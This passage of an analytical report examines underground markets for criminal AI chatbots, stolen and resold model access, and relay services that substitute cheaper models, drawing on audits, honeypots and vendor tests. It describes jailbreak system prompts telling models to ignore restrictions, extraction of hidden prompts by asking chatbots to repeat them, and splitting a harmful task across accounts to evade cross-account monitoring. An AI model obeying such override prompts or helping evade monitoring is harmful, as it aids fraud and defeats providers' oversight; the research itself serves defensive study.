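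The companies that report growth in this trade also sell protection against it. Trellix recommends its own AI product at the end of its findings, and Flashpoint tells readers that they need intelligence from closed channels, which it supplies. Dupont and colleagues criticise the security industry for marketing through fear, although their data came from a company in that industry, where one of them works. Commercial interest does not always lead to exaggeration, since Rapid7 also sells security services but calls the market unstable and warns of "scam-of-the-month" chatbots. A stronger reason for caution about Halcyon's surge is that Muncaster does not say whether the team watched the same channels in both months or removed repeated adverts. The rise from 38 posts to 1,486 could therefore reflect dozens of new sellers or a few persistent ones.

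## Criminal chatbots that were bought, tested or leaked

An advert for a criminal chatbot shows only what the seller promises. To find out what customers receive, researchers have bought subscriptions, tested the chatbots and studied code that leaked from one of them. Some sellers sent nothing. Others supplied chatbots that answered forbidden requests, but these sellers often lied about who had made the model.

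### Fourteen paid services among 13,353 listings

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these services, and its data came mostly from ChatGPT's first year. The researchers searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings from between 30 November 2022 and 12 October 2023. They used GPT-4 to pick out likely adverts, then checked those by hand. Only 25 listings, fewer than one in 500, advertised an AI service for malicious use, so a count of keyword matches would have greatly exaggerated the trade. Those 25 listings promoted 14 services from 11 vendors, and one vendor had posted 11 of them.

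Of the 212 services that Lin and colleagues counted, only 14 were part of the paid market. The other 198 were free chatbots that people had built on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites that host custom chatbots. A program flagged 571 suspicious chatbots on these sites. The researchers sent them malicious requests, trying each request three times, and kept any chatbot that gave at least one usable answer, so one that usually failed could still count. The free chatbots refused about half of the requests for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords.

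### Three sellers took the money and sent nothing

The researchers always asked for a free vouch copy before offering to pay. They obtained nine of the 14 services, two as vouch copies and seven by purchase. They also paid in cryptocurrency for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites said buyers would receive access automatically by email after payment, but they never received it. The seller of another service, DarkBERT, became suspicious when the researchers asked how well it worked, and refused to sell.

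Three of the ten payments therefore bought nothing. With so few payments, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, even if these were a random sample of sellers.

The more expensive services were riskier to buy. Of the 14 services, the researchers obtained all six with asking prices of $65 or less, but only three of the eight that cost $80 or more. Under Klein and Leffler's theory, higher prices should make sellers more reliable, because they give an honest seller more future profit to protect. But a high price also gives a dishonest seller more to steal at once, and a website that takes cryptocurrency directly gives the buyer no escrow.

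Reviews were a better guide than price. Four services had consistently positive feedback, and the researchers received all four. Complaints were harder to find because forum members had described scams involving WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkBERT on discussion pages separate from the adverts. The age of the seller's account was misleading, because WormGPT's seller had joined Hack Forums in January 2021, earlier than any other vendor in the study.

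WormGPT may have been an abandoned business rather than a fraud from the start. According to Simonovich (2025), in the security company Cato Networks' report *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, WormGPT shut down on 8 August 2023, the day a journalist identified its creator. The shop's website was still online in June 2024. If Lin and colleagues paid after the shutdown, the seller no longer had a service to deliver.

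WormGPT's payments also provide rare evidence of a seller's income. Lin and colleagues found that two of its cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The last payment came five weeks after the closure. The 27 bitcoin payments averaged about $990, several times the monthly price of €109, so some customers had probably bought a year's access or a private installation, which Simonovich reports cost about €5,000. The 57 payments in ether, another cryptocurrency, averaged only $27, so some were for less than the monthly price. Unless the seller used other addresses, WormGPT had at most 84 paying customers during this period.

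### Quality had little to do with price

Lin and colleagues tested the nine services they had obtained by making 31 requests, three times each. They took the requests from the sellers' own adverts and demonstrations, which should have favoured the sellers. Software then checked whether malicious code compiled into a runnable program and whether phishing emails were easy to read. The table shows the share of all responses that passed, and whether customers could still get access in March 2024.

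| Service | Asking price | Backend model | Code that compiled | Readable emails | Accessible in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Sold as a jailbreak prompt | 29% | 27% | Yes |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Sold as a jailbreak prompt | 11% | 0% | Yes |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | Yes |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (inferred) | 21% | 87% | Yes |
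| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | No |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | No |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | No |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 (inferred) | 65% | 87% | No |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | 67% | 50% | No |

The researchers found no clear link between price and quality. BadGPT's customers paid $120 a month for what was apparently GPT-3.5 with its usual restrictions, while Evil-GPT performed much better for $10. This would be expected if buyers could not judge quality in advance, because better sellers could not then have charged more.

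Knowing the backend model would not have helped buyers much. XXXGPT and EscapeGPT both used GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak, but 5 per cent of XXXGPT's code compiled, compared with 67 per cent of EscapeGPT's. The jailbreaks probably explain much of the difference.

The team tested 22 compiled programs that were supposed to exploit two known software flaws. None worked against a system that had those flaws. The chatbots' phishing emails were also unimpressive. In a survey, 83 people recognised 78 per cent of them, compared with 69 per cent of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5's release. Many customers therefore got a chatbot that answered them but would have been little help in a crime.

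These results are out of date. *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the best models complete 93 to 100 per cent of Cybench, a set of tasks from professional computer-security competitions. Even if the seller added nothing, a wrapper around a current model could be far more useful than anything on sale in 2023.

### Hidden jailbreaks were easy to recover

The 212 services relied on eight backend models. OpenAI made four of them, Anthropic made two, and the other two were downloadable uncensored models. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 free chatbots. The researchers identified most backends from source code, network traffic or the hosting site's pages.

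To identify the models behind three paid services, the researchers also trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 15,114 answers from six candidate models. In tests on answers from known models, 87 per cent of its matches were right (precision) and it found 87 per cent of each model's answers (recall). The classifier could only choose among the six candidates, so it would have misidentified any other model, but its results for the three services agreed with other clues, such as what the sellers had said.

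The team collected 182 jailbreak prompts. The creators of 143 free chatbots displayed their prompts, while the creators of the other 55 hid them. The team uncovered the prompts behind 54 of those 55 just by asking the chatbots to repeat their instructions.

This weakens the argument that selling access keeps a jailbreak secret. The secrets were often not worth much. EscapeGPT's prompt closely resembled one available online, and public jailbreaks could produce output very similar to that of the paid services, so subscribers may have been paying mainly for convenience.

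People did use free alternatives. The malicious chatbots on FlowGPT had been used an average of 10,603 times each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular chatbots on the same site. These figures are counts of uses, not users, and many of the users may have been experimenting.

### The leaked Mistral service

The best evidence of how many users become buyers comes from a leak. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University in St Petersburg examined the source code of a service that sold "hacking AI" on underground sites. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid for access, according to Antipov.

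The service ran on an open model from the French company Mistral. Its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, told it to pose as an AI without restrictions. The seller had advertised automatic scanning of other people's networks and the creation of viruses that change form to avoid detection, but neither feature existed. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the service only retold publicly available articles about computer security.

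That article's title gives the range of prices the researchers found for general-purpose models sold as hacking tools. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month, so the higher prices may be for longer access or extra features.

About one registered user in 20 paid. The other 3,800 may have realised the advert was misleading, found a free alternative or registered out of curiosity, and some were probably researchers or duplicate accounts. Source code does not normally include customer records, so the user counts must have come from elsewhere, perhaps a database leaked with the code or a counter on the site. A counter would be weaker evidence because the seller could have inflated it.

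A larger leak may have exposed customers of a website using the WormGPT name. SOCRadar found a forum post offering a database of more than 19,000 users, including their email addresses, subscriptions and payment details, supposedly taken in February 2026. Zimmermann reports in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* that a sample looked consistent with real records, but the operators have not confirmed the leak. It is unclear how many of the 19,000 users paid, so they can't all be counted as buyers. If the records are genuine, police could use them to identify customers, a risk that buyers on Genesis Market also faced.

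### Sellers who claimed to have built their own model

Several later services did answer forbidden requests, but their sellers misdescribed the model or made claims nobody could confirm.

Kriminal is a public website with a free tier and subscriptions from $12.99 to $99 a month. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that its chatbot is a jailbreak of xAI's model Grok, although the operators insisted in an advert on a cybercrime network that it was not a jailbreak of somebody else's model. The code that the website sends to every visitor's browser lists Grok as the main engine for all chats and links to the page where the operators buy more credit. The chatbot also named Grok when ThreatDown's researchers asked what it was. The operators had added a prompt telling the model to ignore its restrictions.

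Kriminal's website advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. ThreatDown warns that the operators could report any numbers they liked. Even if the figures are true, users had sent an average of only eight messages each, and 92 subscribers on the cheapest plan could have sent all 18,400 in a month.

Xanthorox was more expensive, at $300 a month or $2,500 a year for an advanced package. Its developer said it used custom models on its own servers and did not depend on companies such as Google. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for the security company Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. It handled malicious programming tasks well and gave the user clear instructions, but its web search only produced an error, and it had no information about fairly recent software flaws. When asked about its model, it named Google's Gemini. It also readily revealed a system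 prompt that contained a jailbreak, which a developer with full control of the model should not have needed.

Chatbots can be wrong about their own origins, so this answer alone would have been weak evidence. Google then confirmed to Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in breach of the company's rules. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the service combined several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and that Google had disabled the accounts it had identified. Customers who had paid for privacy were deceived, because some of their requests had gone to Google, which could monitor them and close the service's accounts.

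Simonovich investigated two chatbots that sellers advertised as WormGPT on BreachForums, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Both wrote a phishing email and a program to collect passwords when asked. Neither seller had trained a new model. The earlier chatbot's system prompt referred to Mixtral, a Mistral model, and the chatbot gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design. The later one said that it ran on Grok. After Simonovich obtained its system prompt, the operator replaced the prompt with one that included instructions not to reveal it, but Simonovich obtained that one too.

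Luciferus is the least certain case. A seller advertised it on the forum Exploit in August 2026 as a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service used Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the cheapest subscription produced code for a remote-control program of the kind criminals use, although Sophos did not run the code. If Sophos is right about Qwen, the seller lied about the model's origin but truthfully claimed that it would answer such requests.

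### What a buyer could have checked

The investigators describe no escrow, deposit or warranty for any of these services. The table shows what a buyer could have used instead.

| Service | Available before payment | What it would have revealed | What could have exposed the deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked Mistral service | The advert and, apparently, free registration | Probably little about the paid features | Escrow with a short trial, because a missing feature is obvious once a customer tries to use it |
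| Kriminal | Free messages and the website's code | The messages showed whether it answered, and the code named the supplier | Reading the code, or asking the chatbot |
| Xanthorox | Public documentation, videos and direct contact with the developer | How the service was supposed to work | A day's use, which revealed the broken web search and the link to Gemini |
| Later WormGPT versions | A well-known name, forum threads and, for one version, a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members | That people had heard of the name | Asking the chatbot, after gaining access |
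| Luciferus | A forum account four months old with 21 posts, and a separate website | Little about the model, but lower prices than on the forum | Nothing conclusive, since even Sophos could not identify the model |

Sellers could easily produce publicity, and buyers could learn little from it. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes a screen recording of Xanthorox as an advertising stunt, and a Telegram channel's members need not be customers. A more useful warning was that all three Luciferus subscriptions cost about 37 per cent less on its website than in the forum advert. The consistent gap suggests a deliberate discount or a fee rather than a typing error, but it also gave a cautious buyer a reason to question the seller.

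Escrow would have been more useful in these cases than the theory implied, because it could have protected buyers who paid for features that never existed. The main difficulty would have been proving where the model came from. An arbitrator might accept Kriminal's own code as evidence, but a screenshot of a chatbot naming its maker is easy to fake.

### How well the lemons model fits

The simplest lemons model predicts that sellers of working services will leave the market. That had not happened in 2023, when seven of Lin and colleagues' ten payments bought a service, and several later services also answered forbidden requests. But the later cases are weak evidence of how common fraud is, because security companies tend to investigate services that have attracted attention, and a website that takes $50 and disappears leaves them little to analyse. The ten payments are better evidence because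 the researchers tried to buy the services they found and also reported the failures.

Low costs may explain why working services survive among frauds. In the earlier $100 example, a real service cost $40 to supply, so honest sellers left once fewer than 40 per cent of offers were real. An operator who only adds a prompt and a payment page to someone else's model may spend much less. At $10 per customer, honest sellers could stay until fewer than 10 per cent of offers were real. Free trials also let some sellers show that their service responds to prompts, even in a market full of frauds.

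Of the nine services that Lin and colleagues obtained, the four still accessible in March 2024 had been among the worst at writing code. On average, 17 per cent of their code had compiled, compared with 53 per cent for the five that had closed. At least three of the better services closed because, in January 2024, OpenAI retired the models they depended on. The closures are therefore not good evidence of a lemons market, in which buyers' distrust drives out better sellers. Of the 25 adverts, 24 were still online, including those for chatbots that no longer worked.

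These closures also give a rough estimate of how long a seller could expect to stay in business. Four of the nine services survived after about seven months, which implies a monthly survival rate of 89 per cent, well above the 44 per cent that kept the patient seller honest in the earlier example. A seller in 2023 could therefore have had good reason to protect a reputation, even though individual jailbreaks often failed quickly. The estimate may be too high, because it leaves out services that never arrived and counts a jailbreak prompt as accessible whether or not it still worked.

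The cases only partly fit the prediction about hidden substitution. Sellers often misrepresented the model, as expected, but the investigators did not catch any of them promising a particular commercial model and supplying a cheaper one. Customers could discover the backend more easily than the theory assumed, often just by asking the chatbot. Asking is less reliable for distinguishing versions of the same model. For example, Kriminal's chatbot identified itself as Grok 4, but the website's code listed versions of Grok 3.

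## Honeypots, audits and investigations of resold model access

Many sellers offer ordinary access to Claude, GPT or Gemini instead of a criminal chatbot. They undercut the official price or serve countries where the providers don't sell. Who pays for this access depends on how the seller gets it. The owner of the account or key pays for *stolen* access. The provider or a cloud company pays for *fraudulently obtained* access, which uses free credit that sellers collect under false identities. The seller pays for *merely resold* access, but breaks the provider's terms by sharing it. One relay service can mix all three kinds of access, and buyers usually see only a price and a model name.

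### Decoy servers, stolen tokens and victims' bills

In December 2025 and January 2026, researchers at the company Pillar Security ran honeypots that looked like companies' poorly protected AI servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that these decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions. Automated programs first scanned the internet for exposed servers. Two to eight hours later, on average, computers linked to a particular marketplace tested what the servers could do. The marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the official price. It accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. PayPal gave customers a possible way to dispute a payment, though they would have had to explain what they had bought.

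A honeypot counts sessions, which doesn't show how many thieves or customers are involved. Forty automated programs, each connecting once an hour, would produce about as many sessions as Cohen and Fogel's average of 972 a day. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign to find servers that connect AI models to files and databases, apparently as a way into companies' networks. The 35,000 sessions therefore can't all be attempts to steal access for resale. The length of the study is also uncertain, since the daily average implies 36 days and another version of Cohen and Fogel's report gives 40.

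The link between the scanning and the marketplace is also partly circumstantial. The operators may have run the scanners themselves or read the results of public scanning services. Many exposed servers run downloadable models, so these servers could have supplied only part of the marketplace's catalogue. The study is good evidence that resellers look for unprotected servers, but it doesn't show how much they sell or to how many people.

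*Signing in without actually signing in*, by the identity-management company Okta, analyses data stolen from 5,871 infected computers. A Telegram channel gave the data away on 2 August 2026. Criminals release such free samples to attract paying subscribers. This one contained 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services, 164 of which had not expired, and 24 working API keys for other AI services.

The 561 tokens came from 404 computers, or 7 per cent of the total. Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens, but this seems to depend on counting general Google logins, which also open email and other services. An unexpired token may not work if the owner has logged out, and some of the accounts may have been free ones that nobody would pay for. But criminals also had a reason to remove the most valuable logins before giving the rest away.

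Victims' bills show that somebody uses stolen access, sometimes very heavily. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant investigated cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, adds that some victims' bills reached $1 million in total. Thieves earn far less than these sums. At a 97 per cent discount, the steepest that Google has found, $100,000 worth of usage would sell for $3,000. A large bill doesn't necessarily mean many users either, because one automated program can run it up.

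In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a group that it calls Storm-2139, alleging that they had used stolen customer credentials to reach its AI services, bypassed the safeguards and sold access. Microsoft distinguished between those who created the tools, those who supplied them, and the customers, some of whom made fake sexual images of celebrities. After Microsoft seized a website that the group used, some members began to blame each other. The case shows that buyers of stolen access sometimes want forbidden output, but not how often, because Microsoft chose to sue over deliberate abuse.

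### Warranties for accounts that get banned

Escrow protects the buyer of a login only until it arrives and works. Some sellers also advertised "guaranteed access", promising new credentials free of charge if the provider banned the first account, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). This is a Chinese report of an interview that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, gave the *Financial Times* in September 2026. According to the same report, Google's researchers found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97 per cent.

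A replacement warranty suits a seller with a large stock. Suppose an account costs the seller $2 and lasts ten days on average. Keeping one customer supplied for 30 days takes about three accounts, or $6. A seller who charges $20 can easily afford this. But a seller who offers a $200 subscription at 97 per cent off charges only $6 and would make nothing. A warranty at that price is believable only if the seller gets accounts for almost nothing, as someone with a steady supply of stolen logins might.

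The warranty also means that a customer whose account is banned only has to wait for a new login, so the relationship can continue and the seller still has future profit to protect. But customers can abuse the warranty by making requests that are sure to get an account banned and then asking for another.

Some warranties end long before the period the buyer has paid for. An advert quoted in eSentire's *Hackers Are Celebrating Holidays Big This Year* offered shared use of a ChatGPT Plus account for $6.99 a month or $34.99 a year, with free replacements for only the first month. The yearly price was about five times the monthly price, so paying for a year saved money only if the account lasted more than five months. The customer shared the account with its original owner, who might change the password at any time.

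Sellers can also offer proof that a login works on the day of sale. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes vendors who advertise stolen tokens together with "checkers", programs that test whether the tokens are still valid.

It is unclear how often sellers honour their warranties. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports Google's finding that average marketplace prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. This suggests that many buyers are getting something useful, because in a lemons market buyers' distrust would push prices down. The increase could also be due to higher official prices or the theft of more expensive subscriptions.

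### Free credit resold as cheap access

Sellers can offer large discounts without stealing from an account holder. Cloud companies give new customers free credit, and a seller who opens many accounts can collect it many times. In July 2026 Okta investigated a reseller of Claude that explained this business on its website. The reseller pooled accounts with promotional credit, such as the $100 that Amazon offered, and charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price per token, the small unit of text by which providers bill. At those rates, $100 of credit sells for $5 to $15, so the reseller profits only if each account costs less than that to open or buy.

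A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them "active". A second reseller, which said it used credit meant for start-up companies, exposed a user count of under 1,000. These counts are more credible than those the chatbot Kriminal displayed to customers, because the resellers apparently didn't mean to publish them. They are also much higher than WormGPT's maximum of 84 paying customers in 2023.

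It is less clear how many people the figure of 881 users represents. Kirk takes it to mean that nearly 900 people were using the service. But few businesses have 99 per cent of their customers active at once, and "active" may mean only that the operator had not closed the account. If only about one in 20 users paid, as on the leaked Mistral service, there would be around 44 paying customers. The number of people with access could also exceed 881, because customers can share keys or resell access.

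Counts of fake registrations are even harder to interpret. Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up with an AI video company from only 251 internet addresses. Kirk says they took place within a month, while the technical report dates them from June 2023 to July 2026. The rate was therefore either 105,000 attempts a month or about 2,800. Neither figure measures how many accounts the attempts produced, or how many of those reached a buyer.

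One vendor offered an account with the same video company for $40. The vendor had created the account and claimed it was less likely to be shut down than a stolen one. The vendor supplied a username and password, but falsely promised that the free trial would turn into a paid membership. An escrow service would probably have released the money anyway, because the login had arrived. The vendor had a history of defrauding customers and had been banned from the forum BreachForums.

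### How relay services charge so little

The largest market for resold access seems to be the Chinese-language one. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a supply chain in which almost nobody controls the whole process and most participants run one or two links. Some merchants open or acquire accounts in bulk, and others supply them with phone numbers, payment cards or identity documents. A relay operator buys the accounts, collects customers' payments through WeChat or Alipay, and spreads their requests across the accounts. Its customers include developers, companies and smaller resellers, who repackage the access and sell it on the shopping site Taobao.

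Customers often pay 1 yuan for usage that officially costs $1, which is about 15 per cent of the official price at the September 2026 exchange rate. Qian reports prices as low as a tenth or even a twentieth of the official price.

One reason is the gap between subscription and pay-per-token prices. A provider may charge $200 a month for a subscription and expect most subscribers to use only part of their allowance. Suppose the full allowance would cost $2,000 at the per-token rate. A relay operator who divides it among several customers at 15 per cent of that rate can collect $300 and make a profit of $100 without stealing anything. At 10 per cent the operator only breaks even, so lower prices require a cheaper source, such as free credit, unused quota, educational discounts or stolen payment cards. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from stolen cards.

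Operators can also cheat customers by substituting a cheaper model or charging for more tokens than a job should need. The extra tokens may be accidental, because providers charge much less for text that an account has recently sent and the service has stored, and a relay that keeps switching accounts loses this saving. If a job uses three times as many full-price tokens through a relay, a customer who pays a tenth of the official rate saves 70 per cent instead of 90.

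Some Chinese developers say that relay operators make most of their profit by selling records of customers' requests and the model's answers, which other companies could use to train their own models. Qian found datasets of Claude's answers circulating without a clear source, but could not verify that relay operators had supplied them. If the developers are right, an operator could lose money on every request and still want to keep its customers. It would also have a reason to supply the real model, because records from a cheap substitute would be worth less to an informed buyer.

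| Access | Price as a share of the official one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or illicitly resold accounts, at the steepest discount | 3% | IT之家 |
| Claude through pooled promotional credit | 5% to 15% | Okta |
| Chinese relay services | Usually 10% to 30% | Qian |
| Marketplace in Operation Bizarre Bazaar | 40% to 60% | Cohen and Fogel |

A low price is therefore not a reliable sign of where the access came from. The marketplace that Cohen and Fogel connect with stolen access charged more than many relay services do. "Unlimited" plans aren't a reliable sign either. David describes one at about $60 a month that Google believes runs on stolen keys. The reseller with 881 users also offered them, but attributed its prices to promotional credit.

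### An audit of 24 relay endpoints

*Real Money, Fake Models* contains the most detailed test of what relay services supply. The researchers began with code published alongside academic papers. Of 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 sent requests through a relay service. The researchers then searched for the same services in other code and identified 17 services that 187 papers had used.

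Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals whose identity nobody could verify, and only one had a valid company registration. A cheated customer would therefore struggle to find anyone to sue. Four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. If they closed over a period of about six months, a service had roughly a 96 per cent chance of surviving each month, which is high enough for a patient seller to value repeat business.

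The researchers then tested eight models on each of three popular services between September and December 2025, for a total of 24 endpoints. An endpoint is the address at which a service offers a particular model. Qian says they audited all 17 services, but the tests of quality and identity covered only these three.

The researchers used a fingerprinting program to identify the models. It sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are the closest match. Eleven endpoints, or 45.83 per cent, failed because the closest match was not the advertised model. The grouping in the table is based on the published matches.

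| What the answers most resembled | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A small downloadable model from another developer | 4 | GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B |
| A version without extended reasoning | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled DeepSeek-Chat |
| Another release of a similar model | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat resembled a dated release of DeepSeek-V3 |
| A newer or larger model from the same developer | 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash resembled Gemini 2.5 Flash |

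Only the first six failures, a quarter of the endpoints, look like the substitution economic theory predicts, in which the seller saves money by supplying a weaker model. Supplying a larger model would not normally save the seller money, so some of the last four may be errors or careless routing. Customers could still overpay in these cases. One service charged about seven times the official rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although its answers resembled those of the newer model.

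When the researchers tested the fingerprinting program on six of their own endpoints, it missed 5 per cent of substitutions and wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. But a real relay may add its own instructions, which could change the answers even if the model is the same.

The program is also better at detecting a difference than at identifying the replacement. On two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model of that size should have done much worse. The services may have used a stronger model that was missing from the program's database, or GPT-5 with altered settings.

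A second test checked whether each endpoint's answers could plausibly have come from the same source as the official ones. It found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. The result supports the finding that the services often behaved differently but can't show why.

A service can supply the right model and still return bad answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test on all three services, but its score on a set of medical questions fell from about 84 per cent to about 37. The researchers suggest that the services had switched off or restricted its reasoning to save money. The three services' scores were nearly identical, so they may also have shared a supplier or a faulty setting. Eleven of the 17 services were built on the same family of open-source software.

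### Price lists, uptime rankings and test sites

The three audited services differed enough for a good reputation system to be useful. One scored an average of 2.6 points below the official service on mathematics and science questions, and the other two scored 6.5 and 9.8 points below it. The service with the smallest gap also had three of the four endpoints that raised no warning signs in any test.

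The audit found no relationship between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, so customers couldn't have identified the better service by its price. *Real Money, Fake Models* says this refutes the idea that expensive relays are more faithful, but 24 endpoints from three sellers are too few for such a firm conclusion. The margin of error was about three times the estimated effect.

Qian describes public community lists that instead rank the leading relay services by current price and by uptime, the share of time that a service is available. A program can measure both without relying on customers' opinions, so they are harder to fake than five-star reviews. The lists would have shown customers which services failed often.

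But sellers can also rise in these rankings by substituting a cheaper model, which lets them lower their prices. Substitution can improve uptime too. When a provider bans a relay's accounts, an honest operator has to return errors until it finds new accounts, while a dishonest one can send the requests to another model and appear to have stayed online.

Customers sometimes notice the substitution anyway. Chinese users say 降智 when a model seems to have become less intelligent, but they usually notice this only on complex tasks and can't prove what happened. The audit helps explain why. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43 per cent and GPT-4o-mini, the model it seemed to have replaced, scored 45 per cent. Someone who used the relay for questions like these could sincerely recommend it. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3 per cent and GPT-4o-mini scored 14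 per cent.

Some sellers now display verification badges for their models, and independent sites offer automated tests of relay endpoints. The sites are potentially much more useful than badges, since a seller can put a badge on its own page. Nobody seems to have independently measured how often the sites detect a substituted model. A seller who recognises the test questions could send those to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. It could also switch models after passing a test honestly. The audit's researchers therefore recommend mixing small tests with ordinary requests, every day or every few thousand requests.

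Even imperfect tests could improve sellers' behaviour. In the earlier example, substitution raised a seller's monthly profit per customer from $60 to $90. A patient seller with a 96 per cent chance of surviving each month does better by staying honest if customers have at least an 8 per cent monthly chance of discovering a substitution. A monthly test that could catch 95 per cent of substitutions would give customers a 9.5 per cent chance even if the seller evaded nine tests out of ten. This works only if customers see the result and leave, and a customer paying a tenth of the official price may stay.

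### What relay customers seem to want

Most customers of relay services appear to want cheap access or access from a blocked country. Qian lists students, professors, technology workers, hobbyists and companies. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* also describes buyers who want a bargain and many who live in China, where they can't buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. The published code of the 187 academic papers is firmer evidence that people use relays for lawful work.

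This evidence is limited because Qian's profiles come from informal conversations, and a search of academic code was bound to find academics. Someone who uses a relay for fraud has no reason to publish the code. Okta points out that relays can also attract criminals, because they accept cryptocurrency, ask for little personal information and may hide the customer's internet address from the provider.

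Resold access also has a large commercial use in copying models' abilities, which is neither ordinary work nor crime in the usual sense. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts had been helping Chinese laboratories copy its models, and the White House made similar accusations in April. Qian argues that both mistook a general market for one built by a few laboratories. The two accounts are compatible, since a laboratory could buy from the same suppliers as a student.

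The audit compared how three models answered harmful requests, disguised with known jailbreaks, through relays and through the official services. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the relays' answers were less harmful every time. With one jailbreak, they scored about 0.67 on a harmfulness scale, compared with 0.90 for the official service. Results for the other two models were mixed. An ordinary relay would therefore give someone seeking forbidden output anonymity, but not a model that is reliably more likely to comply. Wrapper services differ because they add a jailbreak, even when they buy their access from the same relays.

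The claim that most customers of relay services want cheap access, or access they are otherwise blocked from, is plausible. But no one outside the services has a representative sample of what customers ask, so there is no reliable percentage.

### Why a ban misses the customer

When a request comes through a relay, the provider sees the relay's account and usually the relay's internet address, not the customer's. If the request breaks the rules, the provider can refuse it or suspend the account, but it doesn't know which customer sent it. The relay then moves that customer to another account. Qian reports that if a ban closes the whole service, suppliers can replace the relay within hours.

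A ban can affect other people more than the person who caused it. Customers who share the suspended account may lose work in progress, and the relay loses what it paid for the account. Operators therefore have some reason to filter harmful requests or expel customers who keep getting accounts banned. None of the investigations shows relay operators doing either. If accounts are cheap enough, replacing them costs less than taking these steps.

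Okta reports that when some providers detect abuse of stolen access, they log the victim out and remove the victim's payment card. This limits the bill and makes the stolen token useless, but the thief's customer can ask for a replacement under the warranty.

Stricter identity checks raise the cost of each new account. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government document and a live photograph. According to Qian, suppliers respond by faking the checks or paying people in poorer countries to complete them. Qian compares this to a black market in iris scans for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, where a scan sold for under $30. If a verified identity cost $20, buying one to collect $5 of free credit would lose money, but buying one for a $200 subscription shared by several customers could still be worthwhile. Checks could therefore eliminate the cheapest sources of accounts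 and raise relay prices without closing the market.

Pooling also makes it harder for a provider to recognise misuse. A customer can spread the steps of a harmful task across several accounts so that each account's requests look harmless. One account may also contain the unrelated work of dozens of people. Anthropic has used its Clio system, which looks for patterns across accounts, to uncover a network that generated search-engine spam. Qian expects Clio to be less effective against someone who deliberately divides a task.

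The number of accounts a provider bans is therefore a poor measure of how many people misuse its models. A relay might lose 50 accounts while serving one persistent offender, or lose one account that 50 people shared. The relay's own records could show which happened, since the operator has to know which customer to charge for each request.

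## Download counts and free sharing of uncensored models and jailbreaks

Unlike relay operators, people who give uncensored models away keep no records of who uses them. The models run on users' own computers, where the original developer can't see them being used. The main evidence of demand is therefore the number of downloads on a public repository. Because the models are free, there is no payment for escrow to protect.

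### How many models there are

Most of the sharing takes place on Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists publish models. By June 2024 it hosted more than 700,000 language models, too many to test one by one, and uploaders often say little about what they have changed. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead traced where each model came from. A model is probably uncensored if someone trained it on harmful answers or built it from another uncensored model, even if its page doesn't say so. The researchers gathered 17,104 models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and linked them to the models and datasets used to make them. They trained a program on 2,436 labelled models, half of them uncensored, to classify the rest.

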